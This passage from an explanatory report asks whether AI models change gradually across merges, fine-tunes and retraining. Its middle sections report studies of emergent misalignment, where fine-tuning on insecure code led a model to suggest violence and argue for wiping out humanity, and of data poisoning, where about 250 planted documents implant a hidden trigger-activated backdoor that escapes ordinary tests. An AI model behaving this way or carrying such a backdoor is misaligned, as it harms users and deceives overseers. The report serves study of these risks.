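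Gilestro postponed the two skills with conflicting conventions to the last two generations, but the collapse still began in the fourth, before the lineages had learned those conventions. He suggests that conflicts determine how much damage each merge does, while something else that increases with each generation determines when the damage becomes irreparable. That factor could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold, but the experiment did not separate the two.

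Gilestro tested some of the biological comparisons only in simulation:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Averaging outputs cancels the benefit of extra parents for rare skills | Proof and simulation only |
| Merging skills that depend on one another harms the offspring | Simulation only |
| How widely models choose their partners affects adaptation | Simulation only |
| A merged model can exceed every parent | Simulation, small networks and language models |
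| Conflicting conventions prevent successful merging | Simulation, small networks and language models |
| Drift without conflict does not prevent it | Small networks and language models |

The second claim is the most relevant to ruggedness. In Gilestro's simulations, when the value of one trait depended on many others, as in an NK landscape with a high K, crossing two good parents could give offspring worse than either. That the skills of real language models depend on one another in this way is still a hypothesis, and Gilestro notes that nobody yet has a way to measure it.

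### The merges that nobody publishes

A serious objection to using merges as evidence of smoothness is that developers pick parent models they expect to be compatible, try several recipes and publish the best result. If only 5 per cent of merges worked, someone who tried 50 would still have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that did. Merged models have ranked near the top of public leaderboards, but this is weak evidence of how the average merge performs.

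Merges that nobody selected for success look much worse. Cao and colleagues drew 25 random groups of eight adapters from a public collection for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. In about two thirds of the groups, the merged model lost more than 30 per cent of a specialist's performance on its worst task. Only one group stayed within 10 per cent of the original models. This test is harsh because it combines eight parents and judges each merge by its worst task. Merges of two random parents would probably do better. Lee and colleagues counted 15 of 22 merges as harmless, but they call a merge harmless if it stays near or above the base model, so a merge can qualify after losing most of what made its parents worth combining.

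The choice of test can also make merging look more successful than it is. Song and Zheng cite work by Tam and colleagues, who found that many reported gains shrink or disappear when a task requires the merged model to use several of its inherited skills together.

The objection weakens the case for smoothness more than the case for evolution by merging. Natural selection also discards failures, and a lineage can adapt even if most of its offspring are poor, as long as it can produce and test enough of them. Averaging weights takes little compute compared with training, so a low success rate may be acceptable. Gilestro tried this by keeping a merge only if it scored better than the unchanged parent. The lineages avoided the collapse, but this rule rejected 44 per cent of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them by the sixth, and the lineages finished no better than those that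 had never merged.

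## Small fine-tuning and retraining changes with large effects

Merges are much rarer than fine-tunes among public models, so most inherited change accumulates through further training. Fine-tuned models generally resemble their relatives, but fine-tuning on a few thousand narrow examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. A few hundred documents in the pretraining data can also give a model a hidden behaviour. Retraining a small image-recognition network with one starting weight changed can produce very different final weights, though the new network performs about as well as the old one.

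### Family trees of public models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the ancestry of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The site had passed three million models by 2026, according to Gilestro. Developers can record which model they started from, and these records form family trees. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model. Five of these were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantisations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants.

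Most family trees are wide and shallow. The data contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child and about 120 million sibling pairs, so the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings. Only about a fifth of the children have a parent that is itself a recorded fine-tune, although some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. The true lineages may be longer, because over 60 per cent of models on the site lack ancestry information, according to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024).

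Laufer and colleagues measured how alike models were by comparing their metadata (labels such as licence, task and language) and their model cards, the documents that describe them. Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, the opposite of what random mutation would produce.

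A little algebra shows how strong the common direction must be. Suppose that each child changes a trait with probability μ, always to the same new value. Parent and child then agree with probability 1 − μ. Two siblings agree if both change or neither does, which has probability

μ² + (1 − μ)²

Siblings agree on a trait more often than parent and child do only if μ, the probability that a child differs from its parent on that trait, is above one half. With μ = 0.15, siblings agree 74.5 per cent of the time, and parent and child 85 per cent. With μ = 0.8, siblings agree 68 per cent of the time, and parent and child 20 per cent. The extra resemblance between siblings must therefore come mainly from traits that most of a parent's children change in the same way. Some of these traits may be trivial, such as the label naming the model's parent, which siblings share and the parent lacks.

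Other changes also tended to go in one direction. Licences changed in 15 per cent of parent-child pairs, mostly from restrictive to permissive terms, even where this may have broken the parent's terms. The listed task changed in 23 per cent. Descendants of multilingual models tended to list only English, and a child's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

These trees are good evidence of heredity and directed variation but poor evidence of continuity, because Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models rather than their weights or performance. A developer can change a model's licence without changing the model, and two fine-tunes with identical labels can behave very differently.

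### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Models trained on matched control data did not do this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

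Most studies measure emergent misalignment as Betley and colleagues did. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (agreement with human values) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense from models that training has broken.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect more widely, with eight models and 13 training data sets. The 3,202 test items covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 data sets, the researchers also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no broad misalignment. Each pair of models had the same parent, prompts and training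 settings, so the content of the answers caused the difference.

Fine-tuning on answers unrelated to code has also produced misalignment, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and even harmless answers that express unpopular tastes in art or music. The change to the model can be very small. Some researchers have induced misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which computes its change to a table of weights by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, training then sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

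Control datasets sometimes cause misalignment too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the low-rated answers caused more. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's earlier safety training whatever the new examples contain.

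Emergent misalignment violates quasi-independence as much as continuity, because changing how a model writes code also changes how it answers a bored or worried user. A developer who tested only the code might see a modest difference between parent and child and miss that the child had become unfit for sale as a general assistant.

The spread to other subjects follows a pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's internal signals to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data, for 12 combinations of model and training data. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That figure overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported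 the network layer that gave the best fit. Still, a developer could use such a measurement to guess where a fine-tune might go wrong before running it.

Li and colleagues also rewrote training data in a different format while keeping the content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into short computer programs that returned the same advice. Such edits might seem cosmetic to a human reader, but they reduced misalignment, a side effect of the training, by 52.5 per cent on average.

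### Sudden or gradual onset

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained with a rank-1 adapter becomes misaligned within a narrow window of training steps. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that behaviour changed well after the training updates were largest. If so, a developer watching only the model's answers would notice the change late.

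Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment but not its link to a sudden internal change. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and saved the adapter every five steps. The adapter's weights changed direction sharply around step 200, but this did not match the changes in the model's answers. Later phases had many such turns, whether the model was getting better or worse.

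About 40 safe examples removed most of the model's misalignment. Further risky training did not bring it back, largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again. The effect of such a superficial feature of the data is a reason for caution about other claims in this field. Rao and colleagues studied only one model, so their failure to find a consistent internal transition doesn't show that other models lack one.

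Zhang and colleagues, in the study that used the chemistry forum, found a graded response. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. The two pictures may be compatible. If most of the fall in loss happens within 50 of 1,000 steps, misalignment will appear to jump when plotted against steps and to rise smoothly when plotted against loss. A fixed cut-off can sharpen the picture too, since an answer whose rating slips from 31 to 29 goes from acceptable to misaligned. (Similar questions arise about jumps that appear with scale.)

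Selection depends more on the difference between the parent and the finished child than on the path between them. A gradual path would help if developers could stop at a point where the model had learned the new task without the side effects. Zhang and colleagues looked for such models by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They found no version that learned the narrow task at least as well and was meaningfully less misaligned. However, the training task was itself harmful, so a useful skill might be easier to separate from its side effects.

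### A few documents in a large training set

Pretraining can also be sensitive to small changes in the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents can implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. About the same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, so the planted documents made up a far smaller share of their data.

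Gilestro sees the 250-document result as another case of a rule from his model of inheritance, that the number of copies matters more than their share. In the model, each generation learns from samples of the previous generation's output. If m real examples are added in each generation, and they are a small minority of the training data, the lineage keeps about 2m/(2m + 1) of the original diversity. One real example keeps about two thirds and ten keep about 95 per cent, however large the rest of the training set is.

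The comparison is suggestive, but the two results have different explanations. His model concerns whether a rare item is sampled often enough to survive. In the poisoning experiments, every training set contained the documents, and surprisingly, so much other text did not dilute what the models learned from them. A sampling rule doesn't explain that, or why the number of documents should be near 250.

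A backdoor can also change a model's behaviour without changing its visible fitness. The model may match a version without the backdoor on every ordinary test, and sell just as well, until somebody uses the trigger.

### Retraining after a tiny disturbance

A retrained model can end up with very different weights even if the training recipe is unchanged. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a disturbance can cause this. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then finished training both networks on the same examples in the same order, so any further difference came from that one disturbance.

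The experiments mainly used small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to leave a loss barrier between the altered network and an unaltered copy once both were trained. The same change had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training, or 125 of 25,000 steps. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth of the size of the original random weights, left any barrier.

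Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, so the networks were probably not just shuffled copies of each other. Their internal signals also differed. The disturbance had a large effect on the weights but almost none on accuracy. Across eight training set-ups, average test accuracy stayed between 88 and 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of at most about one percentage point within each set-up.

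Sensitivity in the weights therefore does not imply ruggedness in fitness. If customers care about accuracy, the two networks have similar fitness although their weights are far apart. The difference in weights would matter to a developer who wanted to average the two, because a barrier lies between them. The choice of network might also matter to a customer with unusual needs, because two networks that each get 89 per cent of the pictures right could differ on up to 22 per cent of them, with one right and the other wrong.

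Fine-tuning was generally steadier, since it starts from weights that training has already organised, but longer pretraining did not always make it steadier still. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, that had received different amounts of pretraining. On two of five language tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. It also had the best accuracy, reaching 91 per cent on one of those tasks against 84 per cent for the version with the least pretraining, so greater sensitivity in the weights again did not mean worse performance. Nobody has shown this for the full retraining of a frontier language model, where repeating the run to study one changed weight would be extremely expensive.

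### Four measures of a small change

Whether a change counts as small depends on how one measures it. Four measures are common: the distance between the old and new weights, the number of training examples involved, the compute spent, and the length of the edit to the training recipe. They often disagree:

| Change | Distance in weights | Examples changed | Compute | Edit to the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
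| Alter one starting weight and retrain | Large by the end | None | A full training run | One number |
| Add 250 documents and retrain | Probably large | 250 | A full training run | One small addition to the data |
| Fine-tune on narrow bad advice | Usually small | A few thousand | A small part of a full run | A new set of data |
| Add random noise to finished weights | Set by the amount of noise | None | Almost none | One line |

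The disagreement is clearest for the altered starting weight. The edit is about as short as an edit can be and involves no new examples, but it requires a full training run, and the final weights end up far from those of the original.

The Darwinian condition concerns parents and offspring, so it requires a measure of change in what the offspring inherit. A fine-tuned model inherits weights, so distance in weights is the natural measure. A retrained model inherits a recipe, including the data, so the better measure is the size of the edit to the recipe, counting added or removed examples. The compute needed for each change limits how many variants a developer can try, but it doesn't determine how close two models are.

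Even the right measure of a change's size only roughly predicts its effect. Deleting one super weight can ruin a model even though it alters the weights less than harmless noise does, and raising a learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 looks like a small edit but can make training fail. The important figure for gradual adaptation is the share of developers' ordinary changes that leave competitive success nearly the same.

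The insecure code and the planted documents are weak evidence of ruggedness, because researchers chose them for their bad effects. Evidence from merging is biased toward smoothness, because developers mostly publish the merges that work. A fair estimate would require comparing a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes with their parent models on a wide range of tests. The near-zero results for the controls of Domingues and colleagues suggest that most harmless fine-tunes would pass, while the forum data suggest that some would show side effects.

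### Rare large effects on a smooth landscape

A landscape can be smooth on average and still contain abrupt drops. Suppose 99 out of 100 changes alter a model's score by half a point and the other lowers it by 50. The average change is then only about one point. If tests reveal the bad variant, selection discards it and continues from the other 99, as it does after a lethal mutation.

Effects that tests miss are more serious. In each misalignment test, Rao and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of eight questions, or 400 in total. If a model misbehaved in one answer in 1,000, a test of that size would miss the problem about two times in three (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). The developer might then release the model as an improvement, and others might fine-tune it further. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of gaining a lasting fault that tests miss, a line of 40 generations, about the depth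 of the longest on Hugging Face, would have a 33 per cent chance of carrying at least one such fault. The measured landscape could still look smooth at every step.

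## Whether abrupt capability gains are real jumps

A language model may do no better than chance at a task that a slightly larger or newer model does well. If neighbouring models often differed like this, the fitness landscape of AI would be rugged. Many reported jumps are gradual gains that look abrupt because the scoring is all-or-nothing. But some remain under finer scoring, and whether a model acquires certain skills at all depends on the random seed. The largest jumps of 2026 are between flagship models that differ in too many ways to count as neighbours.

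### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots test scores against training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed at the level of guessing across several model sizes and then rose steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

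In one of their cases, GPT-3 failed a test of how well a model understands words in context, even with 175 billion weights. Its developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested training a model that uses the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later passed with 540 billion weights and without such a change. Scaling up was enough to reach a skill that experts had thought might need a redesign, though a single case is little evidence of how often experts are wrong.

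In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many emergent abilities might be a mirage created by the choice of score. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute, accuracy and exact-match scores jump, while the loss and the probability of each correct word improve along a smooth, predictable curve. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance.

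Wei and colleagues had also conceded that scoring long answers by exact match could make gradual gains look like a jump. They thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scores have a threshold too, since a model's answer changes only when another option becomes the most probable. For the overall score to jump, many questions would have to cross that threshold at about the same model scale.

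Some jumps remained after the scoring method changed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that Schaeffer and colleagues still found emergence in 8 per cent of the data sets with the sharpest breakthroughs in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

### A ten-step task

All-or-nothing scoring can make a modest gain look like a new ability. Suppose that a task has several steps, that every step must go right, and that errors are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes a ten-step task with probability p¹⁰:

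| Accuracy per step | Ten-step tasks completed | Hundred-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | practically none |
| 0.80 | 11% | practically none |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

Given 100 ten-step tasks, the 0.60 model would more likely than not fail them all. The 0.80 model would complete about 11, so the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly. Longer tasks magnify small differences in accuracy. A 1 per cent relative gain in accuracy per step raises the success rate by about 10 per cent on ten-step tasks and about 170 per cent on hundred-step tasks.

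Schaeffer and colleagues explain why the curve is steep, but the steep curve still matters. If users pay only for whole tasks, then whole-task success is what matters to fitness. A customer won't pay for a program that books a trip on the wrong date, even if every other detail is correct. The smooth curve describes how a model's weights affect its accuracy at each step. That accuracy then affects whole-task success, which is closer to competitive success, and the steep curve describes this later link.

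A steep curve doesn't by itself prevent gradual improvement. Whole-task success rises whenever accuracy per step rises, so counting only whole tasks adds no valleys or local peaks to the fitness landscape. But the landscape is nearly flat where accuracy is low. An improvement from 0.40 to 0.50 per step raises ten-step success only from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, which no customer would notice. Customers' choices would therefore barely favour the better model, much as natural selection couldn't favour a rudimentary eye if eyes gave no benefit until they were nearly complete. Developers can still improve models gradually at this stage by selecting for lower loss or by giving partial credit. They need a finer measure than customers use, but they don't need to understand how to design a better model.

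Customers also bring tasks of many lengths. Suppose their tasks are divided equally among lengths of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 steps. As accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and 0.95, the share of all tasks completed rises from 28 to 40 and 53 per cent. It less than doubles, while success on the ten-step tasks alone rises more than fivefold. Some customers will also accept a partly finished job and correct it, which makes the curve gentler still. (How strongly they reward the better model is a separate link.)

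Wei and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks and much larger models better. The choice of score is unlikely to explain this reversal, because a different scale can exaggerate or hide a gain but cannot turn a loss of skill into one. Biologists call this pattern sign epistasis, where the same change helps in one genetic background and harms in another. It is a source of real ruggedness in fitness landscapes. The reversal may depend on the kind of model, since later researchers got the benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

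### Skills that depend on the random seed

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell whether a jump comes from size or luck. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed. They trained the networks on sums up to 35 digits long and tested them on 40-digit sums.

At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one for networks that could handle the longer sums and one for networks that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network of each size would see a jump if consecutive networks came from different clusters, and a fairly smooth rise if they came from the same one. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with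 a continuous score, the highest loss on any part of the answer, so the scoring alone did not produce them.

There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. Networks with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful networks first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values. For each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, they then trained 80 copies with different random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all 80 copies scored around 25 per cent or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did so consistently with only 10 per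 cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent on MMLU, so the clusters mainly separate copies that had learned to answer in the required format from those that had not, a modest skill but one that a customer's software may depend on. The copies' pretraining loss formed a single smooth cluster, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the split was not merely due to general noise in training.

In a third experiment, researchers trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On new sentences where the rules disagreed, most of the six-layer networks scored 100 per cent and some scored zero. This does not conflict with Kwok and colleagues' finding that retrained image networks all reached similar accuracy, because they tested the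 networks on the same kind of pictures used in training.

Such clusters weaken the resemblance between parent and offspring. If a training run acquires a skill with probability q, two independent runs of the same recipe differ in that skill with probability

2q(1 − q)

If each run of a recipe succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that two runs have different outcomes is 50 per cent when q is 0.5, 18 per cent when q is 0.9, and 2 per cent when q is 0.99. Runs therefore resemble each other least when success and failure are equally likely, and more as success becomes reliable. The recipe's average result can still change smoothly. If successful runs score 90 and failures score 10, the average is 10 + 80q, which rises steadily with q.

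Whether a skill gained through a lucky training run carries over to the next model depends on how the developer makes that model. If the developer fine-tunes the successful model, the skill probably remains, but retraining from scratch leaves the result to chance again. Reusing the seed doesn't help if the model size changes, because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the same seed gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes.

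Luck can also mislead a developer choosing between recipes. Suppose the old recipe succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a new one 60 per cent. If the developer runs each once, the new recipe will win 36 per cent of the time, the old one will win 16 per cent, and they will tie the rest of the time. Selection could still favour the better recipe over many trials, but few developers can afford many full training runs of a large model.

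Evidence from the Pythia family of language models suggests that luck matters less in larger models, at least for simple skills. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten random seeds at each model size. In one task, a model was given the numbers 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict the next number. With some seeds, the smaller models never learned to answer 9. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten learned it, though at different points in training. Harder skills in much larger models might still depend on luck, but testing this would take many expensive training runs.

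### Grokking and forecasting thresholds

Abrupt gains can also happen during a single training run. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. Suppose a network is trained on half of the 97² = 9,409 possible addition problems on a clock with 97 hours. It may soon memorise that half while getting only about 1 per cent of the others right. Long afterwards, with no new data, it learns the rule and gets almost all of them right.

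Two versions of a model saved from such a run can have nearly the same training loss but very different value to users. A little extra training sometimes produces an offspring that performs about as well as its parent on the training examples but much better on new ones. A developer who stopped once the training loss no longer improved would miss this gain. However, grokking is best known from small networks trained repeatedly on small data sets. It is unclear how often it affects large language models, which are typically trained on most of their text only a few times.

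Some abrupt changes have gradual or early precursors. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random seeds, and studied when they acquired induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. If "Ms Lopez" appears early in a text, a model with this skill can predict "Lopez" after a later "Ms". Induction builds on a simpler component that looks at the preceding word. The time this component formed predicted when each model would acquire induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15 per cent of training. The best earlier method predicted the same time for all 30 models because their settings were identical.

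Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which looking at the preceding word was useful in itself. The warning sign appeared in all ten runs where the model could not acquire induction. A stricter rule that combined it with further evidence of the mechanism gave no false alarms. Howe publicly recorded each prediction before collecting the data, which makes the result more credible. However, the method works only when researchers already know the skill's precursor, and Howe does not claim that it is ready for frontier models.

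*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a forecast based on scale instead. Researchers would fit a continuous score s to results from models below the threshold, using the bound

1 − s ≤ aλ^(−α)

where λ is scale and a and α are constants. They would then predict where the all-or-nothing score should jump. Suppose that models at three scales, each ten times the last, have step error rates of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the pattern continues, the next tenfold increase will bring the error rate to 0.05 and ten-step success to about 60 per cent. The paper offers this as a way to test whether its theory describes a trained model's behaviour. A failed forecast would count against that description but would leave the underlying theorem intact. For skills that depend on the seed, a useful forecast would also have to give the share of runs that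 succeed at each scale.

Better forecasts would help engineers choose changes that take a model across a threshold. They would make variation more directed without making the landscape smoother.

### Single benchmarks and aggregates

Some recent scores have risen so fast that the details of the scoring matter little. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent, after later rescoring. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model reached 62.7 per cent in September.

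Broad measures have risen much more steadily. The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks, using at least four for each model. Its units are arbitrary, and the environmental organisation Globaia explains that the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Another of its analyses gives about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before.

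The two measures can tell very different stories about the same models. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*:

| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | 158.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | about 20% | 162.5 |
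| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 161.6 |

The ARC-AGI-3 score rose about seventyfold from GPT-5.5 to Opus 5, while the Epoch index rose by 2.9 points. The index's 90 per cent intervals for the two models overlap.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rise steeply partly because the benchmark's scoring formula squares a model's efficiency relative to people, as The Decoder reported when the benchmark was released. A model that completes a level in ten times as many actions as the human baseline earns 1 per cent for that level, and one that takes twice as many earns 25 per cent. A fivefold gain in efficiency therefore raises the score twenty-fivefold.

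Opus 5's gain may also be partly specific to this benchmark. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual ones. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by a much smaller margin and roughly tied with Fable 5. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

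Aggregates, by contrast, can hide real jumps. If an index averaged 40 tests and models jumped from 0 to 100 on each at a different time, each jump would raise the index by only 2.5 points. Epoch's index is not a plain average, but it also dilutes a change on any one test. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 12 successive record-breaking models raised it by 26 points. Eleven of them raised it by 3.2 points or less, and the other raised it by 6.0. This series cannot show a drop because it includes only models that set records. The aggregate is probably the better guide to fitness for a general assistant with many kinds of customer, but a jump on the relevant test could matter more for a product sold for one skill.

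Successive flagship models differ in data, compute and training method, so a jump between them doesn't show that a small change had a large effect. Many modest improvements could add up to the same difference. A small step in version number, such as Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, doesn't show how much Anthropic changed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that version 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a simulated robot test, compared with 27.6 for version 5.1. On the programming benchmark FrontierSWE v2, the score rose only from 56.3 to 69.9.

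A much better controlled comparison kept the model the same and changed its harness, the software that connects it to the games. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, compared with the official 7.8, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's "tripled" implies a higher baseline than the official score. ARC Prize later found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra, which scored up to 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 with one that preserved the model's reasoning.

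These short edits had large effects without changing any weights. If developers pass on a harness with a model, the next version inherits it, so a fair measure of continuity has to include changes to the harness. This comparison is still extreme, because the edit restored the model's memory of its own reasoning. Most harness changes probably have much smaller effects.

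## Changes to architectures, training recipes and model-building code

A change to a model's design has no effect until someone retrains the model. In published experiments, removing a component usually makes a model worse, while adjusting a setting often makes little difference. Where researchers have trained every design in a restricted set, simple hill-climbing works well. Many edits to model-building code stop it from running, and random errors nearly always break it unless someone has written the code so that small errors have small effects.

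### From an edit to a trained model

Adding a little noise to a model's weights always produces a network that computes something. An edit to the design does so only if the code runs and training succeeds. A misspelt name or a missing bracket can stop the code from running, and training can fail if, for example, the learning rate is too high. Even when training succeeds, the result depends partly on the random seed, so the fitness of a design is an average over many possible training runs.

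A program that crashes in its first second wastes almost no compute, so a developer can tolerate thousands of such failures. A large model that trains for weeks and turns out poor wastes far more. A lineage of designs can therefore continue despite a lot of broken code, but only if a good share of the designs that reach full training are worth having.

### What happens when researchers remove a component

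In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) collected 935 ablations from 161 machine learning papers. An ablation is an experiment that removes or alters only one component of a model to measure its contribution. Spiro used them to estimate a distribution of fitness effects, which describes how often changes harm, improve or don't affect fitness, and by how much.

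Of 568 ablations that removed a whole component, 68 per cent made the model worse, 19 per cent were neutral and 13 per cent made it better. Another 213 made minor changes, for example to hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. Of these, 51 per cent made the model worse, 32 per cent were neutral and 17 per cent made it better. Minor changes were harmful less often than removals, as one would expect from Sterelny's argument for gradual adaptation.

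These shares don't measure continuity, because they count a removal that lowers accuracy by half a percentage point the same as one that ruins the model. The sizes of the effects are more informative. Many fell within a narrow range, while a few, mostly harmful, were far larger. Tests of fine-tuning found a similar pattern, a smooth landscape with occasional abrupt drops.

### Whether the landscape explains the match with biology

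Spiro compared this distribution with published ones for eight organisms or their genes, from viruses to humans. After rescaling, its shape was close to those for fruit flies and yeast. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 0.07 for flies and 0.09 for yeast, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The clearest difference was in the share of beneficial changes, which Spiro puts at 1 to 6 per cent in organisms. Because the shapes are similar even though organisms mutate blindly and engineers choose their changes, Spiro concludes that the shape of the landscape determines the distribution, and that directed search only raises the share of improvements.

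The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Continuity depends on the typical size of the effects, which the rescaling removes. If every change to an AI architecture had ten times as large an effect, the rescaled distribution would look the same. The biological data are also partly artificial. Measurements of individual mutations existed for only one virus and one bacterial gene, so Spiro generated samples for the other organisms, including flies and yeast, from published summaries. One number that describes the harmful tail was 0.65 for AI, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for the three animals with published estimates. Spiro says 0.65 falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is above that range.

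Even a perfect match would not separate the effect of the landscape from that of the search method, because Spiro never varied one while holding the other fixed. The kind of change seems to matter, since removals did harm more often than minor changes to the same sorts of model. Foresight isn't needed for 13 per cent of changes to be beneficial. On the smoothest NK landscape, 13 per cent of blind flips would improve a genome with 87 of its 100 digits right. Ablations are also an odd measure of foresight, because researchers often run them to show that a component is needed and expect its removal to hurt performance.

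Spiro acknowledges that removing random parts from an airliner or a large program might produce a similar distribution, simply because both are modular, but replies that AI architectures show other signs of evolution. The number of named architectures grew along an S-shaped curve, and separate groups invented each of 14 features, such as attention, three to five times. However, S-shaped growth is also common outside biology, and Spiro accepts that researchers read one another's papers, so some of these inventions were probably not independent.

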